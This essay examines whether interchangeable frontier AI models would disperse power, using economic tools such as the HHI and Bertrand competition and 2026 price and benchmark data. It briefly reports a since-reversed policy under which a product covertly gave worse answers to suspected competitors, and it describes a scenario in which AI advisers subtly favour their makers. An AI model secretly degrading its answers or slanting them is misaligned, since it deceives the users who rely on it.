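# Would commoditized frontier AI models reduce dangerous concentrations of power?

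## What a commodity model is, and which kinds of power are at stake

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and as the models do more of the world's work, people worry about how much power these companies will hold. One possible answer is commoditization, in which rival models become so alike that a customer can swap one for another. No maker could then overcharge, and perhaps none could dictate terms to everyone else. But the power might move to whoever has the chips, the customers, the data or the unreleased models.

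Talk of commodity models spread in January 2025, when investors were alarmed that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek rivalled much costlier American ones. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, wrote that AI would become "a commodity we just can't get enough of". Kannegieter (2025), in *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously*, observed that this was promising for Microsoft's cloud business but much less obviously so for OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested heavily. The two companies sit at different points in the same supply chain.

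### The AI stack

People in the industry picture that chain as a stack of layers, each of which buys from the layers beneath it. The bottom layer is refined minerals such as gallium, a by-product of processing aluminium ore. Some minerals go into chips, and others into the solar panels, turbines and cables that supply electricity. Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon, then package the resulting logic chips with fast memory to make AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models. Cloud companies fill data centres with accelerators and rent out time on them. AI developers need this compute (chips and machine time) once to train a model and again every time somebody uses it. The top layer is applications such as chatbots, coding assistants and office software.

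Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the mineral end of the stack upstream and the model end downstream. His central idea is that whoever controls a bottleneck, a layer whose input no one else can supply, has leverage over everything made with that input. Kannegieter expects that if models stop being distinctive, value will move "up and down the stack", to the applications people use and the hardware every model needs.

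### Two tests for a commodity

Corn and crude oil are textbook commodities. One tonne of a given grade is as good as another and sells for about the same price, whoever produced it. Similarly, an AI model is a commodity if buyers can swap it for a rival's with little loss and competition has pushed its price towards the cost of running it.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, examined how interchangeable models were and how they were priced in the market of November 2024. To assess interchangeability, they used LMSYS, a leaderboard on which people judge which of two models gave the better answer. A model that leads another by Δ points has a 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) chance of winning a comparison. OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, which gave it a 55.3% chance, and Korinek and Vipra concluded that the leading models were close substitutes. On price, many observers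 thought the labs were barely covering their variable costs. That resembles Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical goods undercut one another until the price equals the cost of one more unit. The leaderboard evidence is limited because it averages over requests from people who are free to try any model, while a company that has built its software around one model may find it much harder to switch.

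A simple pricing rule connects the two tests. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, write it as

P = MC × ε/(ε − 1)

where P is the price that maximises a firm's profit, MC is its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) and ε is roughly the percentage of sales the firm loses when it raises its price by 1%. A firm with an ε of 2 charges double its marginal cost. With an ε of 21 it can add only 5%. The easier it is for customers to swap, the higher ε climbs and the closer the price comes to cost.

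Shapiro and Yurukoglu note that firms typically need some gap between price and marginal cost to recover fixed costs such as research. A model developer's fixed costs include training, which is very expensive, so a price that covered only running costs would leave nothing to pay for the next model. Those running costs are revenue for the firms that supply chips, machine time and electricity, so these suppliers can make large profits even when the model sells at cost.

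### What a commodity is not

A cheap product is not necessarily a commodity. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months after releasing GPT-4. Better engineering alone can cause a drop like that. If a seller's costs fall faster than its price, its margin widens even as customers pay less.

Publishing a model also does not make it a commodity. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, are available for anyone with suitable hardware to download and run. Meta gave away its Llama models on roughly these terms, but the first, released in February 2023, was clearly below the frontier. A customer who needed the best available model could not use Llama instead, even for free.

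The number of makers is also a poor guide to whether a product is a commodity. A city may have hundreds of restaurants, no two of them alike. Memory chips are the opposite case, a standardised good from very few makers. Manufacturers build ordinary DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, to common industry standards, so a computer maker can usually replace one company's parts with another's. Yet three companies dominate the market. Samsung took 37.8% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, a total of 87.1%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

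For a long time those few makers had little control over prices. In the 1980s and 1990s, Japanese manufacturers sold memory below the cost of production and drove Intel and AMD out of the business, and prices kept swinging wildly for years (Fortune, 2026). Then AI data centres began buying memory faster than manufacturers could make it. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company's operating margin was 80% in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that profit came from high-bandwidth memory, a specialised type that sits beside AI accelerators and is less interchangeable. But according to TrendForce, the whole market grew that quarter mainly because contract prices for conventional DRAM rose.

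Ordinary memory in late 2026 is still a standardised good, but it sells for far more than it costs to make. The threat to buy elsewhere holds down a seller's price only if another seller has stock. Micron has used the shortage to change its terms of business. Another article in Fortune (2026) describes 16 five-year contracts under which customers must pay for the agreed volumes whether or not they take them, backed by $22 billion in deposits and letters of credit. The contracts also cap the price, which benefits the buyers. Similarly, if computing capacity runs short, even perfectly interchangeable AI models could sell for well above their running cost.

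### Two routes to a commodity model

Kannegieter sees two ways frontier models could become commodities. Rival developers could keep matching one another's advances, or open models could catch up with closed ones, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun has predicted. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access, usually through an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers.

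The difference matters a great deal to a buyer, such as a hospital that wants a model to summarise patient records. If several closed sellers compete, the hospital can switch to another when its current one raises prices. It needs no accelerators of its own, and it can use models whose developers would never publish the weights. The seller can also watch for misuse and repair or withdraw a faulty version for every customer at once. But the hospital cannot keep a version that the seller retires, or change the model beyond what the seller permits. Competition also doesn't help the hospital if every seller refuses to serve it.

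If the hospital downloads the weights, it can keep its copy for good. It can run the model on its own machines so that no record leaves the building, retrain it on its own cases, and remove the developer's restrictions. But it has to find the compute or pay a hosting company for it, and it depends on some developer choosing to publish the next version.

Competition between closed sellers therefore weakens each seller individually, while open weights weaken the sellers as a group and make the buyer more dependent on the layers below. Either way, as Kannegieter points out, one lab's usage rules constrain people much less once they can get an equally good model elsewhere.

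### Four kinds of power

"Power" in this debate covers at least four different abilities, and a company can lose one of them and keep the rest.

Market power is the ability to keep prices above cost without losing customers. By definition, it is the kind of power that commoditization reduces most directly. Meta had no market power over Llama because competition, as Korinek and Vipra put it, had pushed the price to zero. Yet Meta still kept the largest internet companies from using the model on the same terms as everyone else, because its licence covered only companies with fewer than 700 million monthly users.

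That is gatekeeping power, the ability to refuse others something they need or to set the terms on which they get it. Akimitsu uses gallium to show how much gatekeeping power can differ from market power. If gallium accounts for a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by only 0.1%. But a chipmaker that cannot get gallium cannot make the chip at any price. China, which produces about 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, began requiring licenses to export it in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

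Shaping power is the ability to decide what values, limits and biases go into models that many people use. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which people rely on AI advisers to understand events, and the advisers subtly favour the companies that built them. The developers might have intended this bias, or might never have checked for it. A company could sell its assistant at cost, or give it away, and still influence the judgement of everyone who relies on it. Open weights weaken this power because others can retrain the model, though most users will presumably keep the default version.

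The last kind of power is exclusive capability, an ability that one group has and its rivals lack, such as advanced hacking or automated research. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, from July 2026, suggests that as many as seven labs may now share the frontier, and that a lab may do better to sell products it has built with its best model than to sell the model. Such a lab might offer last year's model at running cost, with no market power over it, while its own staff use a better one that no outsider can buy. A lab could also lose its lead in capability but keep its hold on customers. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect the labs to escape the "commodity trap" by moving into applications, which risks lock-in, where switching suppliers is so difficult or expensive that customers stay even when a rival is as good.

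### Measuring concentration

Arguments about concentration often turn on one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). To calculate it, square each firm's market share and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

with the shares in per cent. Four equal firms have 25% each, 25² is 625, and four times 625 is 2,500. Unequal shares raise the total: the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20%, which comes to 2,600. A monopoly scores 10,000. American antitrust agencies generally regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

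The index is easy to compute but can easily be misused. Shapiro and Yurukoglu argue that market power can't be inferred from market shares unless the products counted are reasonable substitutes. If a few regional shop chains expand across a whole country, for example, national concentration rises even though shoppers in each town have more shops to choose from. They consider the ratio of price to marginal cost a far more direct measure of market power, but outsiders can seldom observe marginal cost and have to estimate it.

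Memory chips show how misleading the index can be, because it fell slightly during the industry's largest increase in sellers' power in years. The market shares for the third quarter of 2025 in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) give an HHI of about 2,880. A year later it was about 2,810, based on Counterpoint figures in a Korean news report, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). It fell because China's CXMT grew from 5% of the market to 9%. Over the same year, SK hynix's operating margin rose from roughly 47%, judging by the growth rates Nam reports, to 80%. CXMT, the challenger, had a gross margin of almost 90%.

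The result also depends on whether one counts firms or countries. Akimitsu finds that the developers of frontier models are widely dispersed by firm but highly concentrated by country. The index was also not designed to measure the other kinds of power. It would not show whether two firms with half the market each had built the same bias into their models. It also leaves out unreleased models, however capable, because they have no sales and therefore no market share.

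### When a concentration is dangerous

Hadshar is concerned about a small group of people coming to make all the important decisions about the future, while most people have no meaningful say and nobody can exercise effective oversight. High prices and large profits do not in themselves amount to this danger. The world is a long way from such concentration. She notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. She also points out that seizing a single government would not meet her definition, because no institution today makes all the important decisions, but it could be a large step towards it.

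A concentration can be dangerous well before it is that extreme. A sensible threshold is the point at which a small group gains power over decisions that affect everyone and no court, electorate, regulator or rival can check it. By that standard, the memory-chip boom is expensive but not dangerous. Evertiq reports that price ceilings in long-term contracts cover nearly half of the volumes customers buy. A Chinese competitor is also expanding, and the manufacturers remain subject to the laws of the countries they work in. By contrast, a group that alone could break into any computer network would be dangerous even if it made no money.

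Money still matters because it can buy other kinds of power. Hadshar counts extreme wealth among the ways a few people might come to influence or bypass existing institutions. Korinek and Vipra expect that if AI ever matches people at all cognitive work, a concentrated market for it would probably give its owners political and social power on an unprecedented scale. But the claim that profits might lead to such power needs its own evidence. Shapiro and Yurukoglu, who doubt that competition in the United States has declined across the board, leave open whether the political power of large firms has grown. Answering that, they write, would take very different kinds of evidence, and the policies that directly control political power are different too: rules on campaign finance, lobbying and media ownership.

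## How far frontier models are commodities in late 2026

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. It tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score over time on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did just as well for 0.04 cents a question.

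How fast prices fall depends a good deal on what one measures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the yearly fall that range from threefold on one mathematics test to a thousandfold at some levels of performance. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) tracks the list price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model, which fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year. Part of the difference may be that prices fall more slowly the longer a level of performance has been available. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level drops by 66% a quarter at first, but by 32% a quarter two years later. One explanation they offer is that a lab can charge a premium for a new ability until competition and better technology bring the price down.

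Falling prices alone do not show that models are commodities, since costs may have fallen too. The price cuts of summer 2026 are better evidence because some applied to models already on sale.

### The price war of 2026

Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. They set one price for input, the text a customer sends, and a higher one for output, the text the model writes. A third, much lower price covers cached input, which is text the system has already processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, compiled the changes that the two companies announced between June and September. In dollars per million tokens, the main ones were:

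| Model | Date (2026) | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 June | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | 30 July | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
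| Claude Fable 5 | June | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |

OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% five weeks after releasing it. Woolf points out that at the old price, Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. Anthropic left the list price of its flagship, Fable, unchanged but lowered the price of cached input. A coding agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, so most of what it processes is cached input. Woolf estimates that the lower cache price alone made Fable 70 to 75% cheaper for coding agents.

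On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies said they were passing on savings from greater efficiency. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the payments company Ramp, called it a price war that was making it harder for the labs to profit. Both accounts can be true. Better engineering made the price cuts affordable, but a lab without close rivals could have kept more of the savings.

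Open-weight models give a rough idea of how close these prices are to running costs, because any hosting company can serve the same weights and undercut the others. DeepSeek launched its small V4 Flash model in April at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. When Luna appeared in June, it cost seven times as much for input and 21 times as much for output. By late September, the new Luna was cheaper than Flash had been at launch for input and less than twice as expensive for output. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, compares open models to generic medicines, which lower the price of older branded drugs while the big companies make their money on newer ones.

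DeepSeek's launch prices may not have been sustainable, which weakens the comparison with it. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla records as the first rise in the list price of an open model. American labs might be selling below cost too. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr asks how much of the fall in prices comes from investors covering the companies' losses. Prices that depend on these subsidies could rise again.

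### How interchangeable the models are

The leading closed models have become harder to tell apart. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from Arena, a leaderboard based on the same kind of human votes that Korinek and Vipra used. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. DeepSeek had 1,424 points, so people would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

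A more intuitive way to compare open and closed models is to ask how long ago the best closed models were as good as today's best open ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) made this comparison on 3 December, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

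Three months is in line with Epoch AI's estimates of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. But the gap is larger for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cyber security at six to seven months.

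Public benchmarks may also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A measured gap of three months would then really be nearly six. The article also says the private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers may keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which serve a degraded version.

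It is less clear whether the gap is closing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, open models took half as long to match the first closed model as they had in the era before. Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Cloutier and colleagues measure how fast others copy a breakthrough, whereas Raschka compares each open release with the first closed model to reach the same score, even if that model only slightly improved on its predecessor.

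For a buyer, the average lag matters less than whether the cheaper model can do the job. Mozilla found that Kimi K3 led a leaderboard for building websites and nearly tied with OpenAI's Sol on a test of agents working in a command line, scoring 88.3 points to Sol's 88.8. But on professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of K3, enough to win about 63% of comparisons. The closed models were also much better at finding several facts scattered through a long document, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. These models are therefore substitutes for a company that builds websites, but probably not for a law firm searching through thousands of pages.

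Many developers already switch between suppliers. Woolf describes changing models in a coding tool as flipping a toggle. Customers of OpenRouter, a service that offers many models through one interface, can switch by changing a line of text. OpenRouter can also send each request to whichever hosting company is cheapest or has capacity. In Mozilla's 2026 survey with the research firm SlashData, 50% of developers used both open and closed models, 29% only open ones and 21% only closed ones. Only 17% complained that open models did not perform well enough, while 27% mentioned the cost of infrastructure. Still, developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tooling. Moving a finished product to another model takes more work than trying one out.

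### Why models converge

Rival labs hire from the same pool of researchers and work on similar problems, so one lab's advance seldom stays unique for long. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one lab deploys a breakthrough, then the others work out what it did and reproduce it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, with the same input and output prices and, in Woolf's judgement, comparable performance. Neither company could have copied the other's finished model in two days, so they must have reached that level largely in parallel.

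Open releases spread capabilities more directly. On 15 October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model that has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. The model runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory, and seven hosting services offered it from the first day. Amazon's Ergo replaced it as the best American open model less than seven weeks later.

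These releases depend on decisions that the developers can reverse. Before October, Alderson had worried that open weights were disappearing, because Meta had stopped releasing them and Alibaba was offering some new models only through its own service. Muse Spark Open partly eases that worry, but its licence has "limited commercial terms", and Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). When a developer publishes its second-best model, it puts pressure on the price of other developers' second-best models but has much less effect on the price of the best one.

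Models also converge through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers (ideally with the reasoning that led to them), and trains its own model to produce similar text. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers from scratch. Companies also commonly use distillation to make small versions of their own large models.

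In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many routes, including cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies, to get around regional restrictions and avoid detection, while teams of developers shared premium subscriptions to save money.

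China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless the next day. It said that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and that Washington was trying to suppress competition (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The agencies and the ministry agree that distillation is generally legitimate, but disagree about whether these companies obtained the outputs improperly. The agencies also make a stronger claim about how much of China's progress depends on distillation.

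That stronger claim matters for commoditization because, if open models owe most of their progress to distillation, they will always need a better closed model to learn from, and closed labs could widen the gap by guarding their outputs more carefully. If Chinese labs could do nearly as well on their own, guarding outputs would only slow them down. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026), one American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Alderson adds that distillation works only if the developer already has a strong base model. Developers therefore need considerable skill and compute of their own.

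### How concentrated the suppliers are

By one measure, the market for models is not very concentrated. Akimitsu calculated a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 1,149 from suppliers' shares of activity on OpenRouter on 20 July 2026. A market divided equally among about nine firms would have the same HHI, which is well below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. The largest supplier had 19% of the activity, and every other supplier had less than 16%.

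The picture by country is very different. Akimitsu also calculated an index from the nationality of the organisations that release frontier models, and it rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models, released up to July, so the direction of change is more reliable than the exact number. A split of 16, 6 and 1 between three countries would produce that figure, and moving three models from the first country to the second would lower it to about 4,740. In the whole of 2025, Chinese organisations released 48% of the 164 models and American ones 41%.

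These two results are not directly comparable, because one counts use and the other counts releases, but OpenRouter's data allow a like-for-like comparison. Chinese developers accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July and American developers for 33%, which gives an HHI by country of about 5,450. Customers there can choose among many firms, but nearly all of those firms are subject to either the Chinese or the American government.

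OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, however. Woolf calls it the place people go for open-weight models, and in August, eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens on the platform were open-weight. It therefore attracts customers who like to shop around. Its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who use chatbot apps. Counting tokens also gives cheap and expensive models the same weight, even though a million output tokens cost 50 cents from GPT-6 Luna and $50 from GPT-6 Astra.

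Revenue gives almost the opposite impression. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's alone at more than $65 billion in August. As a rough illustration, if Anthropic earned $65 billion a year and OpenAI $35 billion, the index would fall to 1,800 only if all other developers together had about $74 billion in revenue, divided among many small firms. Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from applications built on their models, which customers may keep using for reasons other than the model itself. But OpenRouter's data clearly leave out most of the revenue in the market.

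Open models are also used substantially outside OpenRouter. The hosting company Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues say is twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Customers can run a large amount of work on cheap open models and still spend most of their money on a few closed ones.

### Which models pass the tests

Small, cheap models come closest to being commodities. Several developers offer models good enough for routine work such as sorting messages or summarising short documents, and customers can change supplier easily. OpenAI's cheapest model now costs roughly what DeepSeek's cheapest did in April. Some of these prices may be too low to last, but no seller could raise its price far above the others and keep its customers.

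The models in the next tier, which includes GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and the best open models, are only partly commodities. For much everyday programming, a customer can swap one for another. Yet Opus 5.5 costs exactly twice as much as GPT-6.1 Sol for input, output and cached input, and a seller of a true commodity, such as corn, couldn't charge twice the going price. Some customers evidently think Opus is better for their purposes or don't find it worth the trouble to switch. Quality still matters in this tier, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol within a week when it disappointed users.

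The best models are not commodities, at least at first. In September, Fable 5.1 and Astra both cost a hundred times as much per token of input and output as GPT-6 Luna. Their identical prices might reflect fierce competition, or two sellers who saw no need to undercut each other. Either way, the premium for a given level of performance did not last. Within three weeks, Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5, which it said matched Fable 5.1, at 40% of the price for input and output. OpenAI took 26 days to offer a model comparable to Astra at a fifth of the price. The labs undercut their own flagships much sooner than open models could, which is why Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks.

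Customers still pay for the newest models. According to data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, the average cost per token had fallen by October to 43.3% of its April level, but total spending had risen. Woolf attributes this to models improving faster than they get cheaper. A lab can therefore keep earning a great deal as each model loses its price premium, provided it always has a better one to sell.

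Anthropic's accounts suggest that its prices are on average well above running cost. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, against the $65 billion in revenue that Cloutier and colleagues report. Even if all of that spending had gone on serving customers and none on training, revenue would have been about 1.6 times the cost of serving them. By the pricing rule that Shapiro and Yurukoglu use, a markup of that size implies Anthropic would lose at most 2.6% of its sales if it raised prices by 1%, while a seller of a true commodity would lose nearly all of them. The estimate is rough because it leaves out other running costs and assumes the company sets prices to maximise current profit, which a firm in a price war may not do.

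How quickly a frontier model becomes a commodity depends on what the buyer needs. Another closed lab may match it within days, and an open model matches it on general benchmarks after about three months. Open models take at least twice as long to match the best available help with cyber security. Models that a lab keeps for its own use are not in this market.

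## The argument that interchangeable models disperse power, and the theory against it

The case for interchangeable models as a protection against concentrated power has five premises:

1. Frontier models become interchangeable.
2. A seller whose customers can leave cannot dictate prices, terms or values.
3. So the companies that make models lose power.
4. Nobody else gains the power they lose.
5. The power that remains is less dangerous.

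The first three premises concern only the model makers. If someone else gains the power they lose, it has moved rather than dispersed. That could still be an improvement if the new holder can do less harm with it. In late 2026, small, cheap models are already close to interchangeable, while the best ones become so only after a delay. Assuming that this delay disappears helps to test the rest of the argument.

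### Why being able to leave matters

Suppose a lab forbids a newspaper to use its model for articles about the lab. If nobody else sells a model as good, the newspaper can only obey or complain. But if four rivals do, it can switch that afternoon. The lab then has little reason to try such a rule, even if its managers are selfish and no regulator is paying attention.

In July 2026, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski made a related case against keeping the most capable AI inside a few companies, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he argues that if companies restrict access in the name of safety, a handful of them will decide who can work at the frontier and what research is allowed. His example is an Anthropic policy under which a product could give worse answers,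 without saying so, to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski objected to the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make.

Konwinski points to the internet as a precedent. The telecom and computing companies of the time had good reason to make it a closed system. Instead, Vint Cerf helped develop shared protocols that let different networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it without asking permission. Konwinski also expects wide access to make AI safer, because medicine, aviation and engineering improved when many people could look for mistakes. If so, any concentration of power that remained after models spread would also be easier to correct. Critics reply that wide access gives more people dangerous abilities.

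The Anthropic episode shows that relying on customers to leave fails when they can't see the problem. A slight political slant in a model's answers would be as hard to notice as an unannounced drop in quality. Competition between sellers of closed models should therefore restrain prices better than it restrains the models' values. Open weights help more with values, because outsiders can test a fixed copy for as long as they like and the developer can't quietly change it.

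Konwinski does not expect cheap models to disperse power by themselves. He wants universities, companies and the public sector to share a research commons with frontier-scale compute, funded by public and philanthropic money. With very little compute, a university that has the weights of the best model can study it but can't train the next one.

### Bertrand competition

Economists often use Joseph Bertrand's model to explain how rivals restrain each other's prices. Suppose two labs sell identical AI models, and each spends $3 to complete a task. If both charge $6, either lab can win every customer by charging $5.99. The other can then charge $5.98, and so on down to $3. Neither lab has a reason to change its price from there, because it would lose money on every task if it charged less and lose all its customers if it charged more. Economists call this result a paradox because it requires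 only two sellers. In practice, even markets with many sellers seldom work this way.

The result depends on several conditions, and Narayanan and Kapur think inference, the business of running trained models for customers, meets them unusually well. At least three labs make models that perform similarly, and customers can compare them on hundreds of public benchmarks. The labs' costs are alike because knowledge spreads quickly between them. An AI company can serve customers almost anywhere, unlike a railway, which could be the only one in a town. Routing tools make it easy to switch. The labs can also change prices freely, and Narayanan and Kapur think competition from slightly weaker models would defeat any attempt to collude.

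A seller could keep a margin if the conditions were relaxed. If a task costs one lab $2 and its rival $3, the first lab can charge just under $3 and keep almost a dollar. If neither lab has enough chips to serve more than half the customers, undercutting gains them less because neither can take the whole market. Narayanan and Kapur expect such shortages to be temporary, but they note that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects scarce compute to keep the labs' margins high. The basic model also assumes that sellers set prices once, but real labs set them repeatedly, and a lab that expects its rival to match every cut within hours may decide not to cut.

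Anthropic's revenue is at least 1.6 times its cost of serving customers, so the market has not reached Bertrand's result. Narayanan and Kapur are arguing about where the market will settle once expensive training runs stop producing much better models. They estimate that if the industry had to recover $4–8 trillion of investment over five years at a net margin of 5%, it would need $16–32 trillion in revenue a year. The higher figure is about a quarter of world output.

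If competition leaves closed labs unable to pay for training, they could merge, leave the market or sell something other than the model. Developers of open-weight models have the same problem from the start. Any hosting company can sell access to their models without having paid to train them, so somebody has to pay for the next model out of other income.

### Who keeps the gain

Suppose completing a task is worth $10 to a user. The model maker's own cost is $1, and the chips the task uses up cost $2 to make. The task therefore creates a gain of $7, and who keeps it depends on where there is competition.

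| Who competes | Price of chips | Price of the task | Model makers keep | Chipmakers keep | Users keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model maker, many chipmakers | $2 | $10 | $7 | $0 | $0 |
| Many model makers, one chipmaker | $9 | $10 | $0 | $7 | $0 |
| Many model makers, many chipmakers | $2 | $3 | $0 | $0 | $7 |

A lone model maker buying from competing chipmakers pays $2 for chips, adds $1 of its own costs and charges the full $10. If model makers compete but there is only one chipmaker, the chipmaker can raise its price to $9. Users still pay $10 after the model makers add their $1, so they gain nothing even though models have become perfect commodities. Users keep the $7 left after costs only when chipmakers and model makers both face competition.

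The example is deliberately stark. Real users don't all value a task equally, so a firm with no rivals usually leaves its customers some of the value. If the task is worth $10 to half of them and $7 to the rest, the lone chipmaker does better to charge $6, so that the task costs $7 and everyone buys it. It then earns $4 on every task instead of $7 on half as many, and the users who value the task at $10 keep $3 each.

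### Complementary assets and bottlenecks

A cloud company, the owner of a popular app or anyone else whose product people need alongside the model could be in the same position as the chipmaker. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, use the economist David Teece's 1986 framework for explaining who profits from an invention. Teece argued that this depends partly on whether the inventor can keep others from copying the idea, and partly on who controls the complementary assets, meaning the other things a firm needs to turn the idea into a product customers will buy.

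Azoulay and colleagues identify six such assets in AI: the computing environment for training, the infrastructure for serving customers, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and improvement from user feedback. They think secrecy and patents won't keep new firms out for long, but control of these assets probably will. They therefore doubt that publishing a model is enough to create competition. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominated the market for synthetic insulin more than two decades after patents on its formulation expired, because of their brands and distribution.

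The leak of Meta's first Llama model was an accidental test of this argument. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began accepting requests for access from researchers, somebody posted the weights online. Within a month, outside developers had produced many variants. By the end of the year, 30% of new language models from startups and universities started from Llama or a model derived from it. Yet customers continued to adopt closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The leak made it much easier for outside developers to experiment, but did not give them the compute to train a successor. Meta itself planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators by the end of 2024, worth roughly $10 billion at retail prices.

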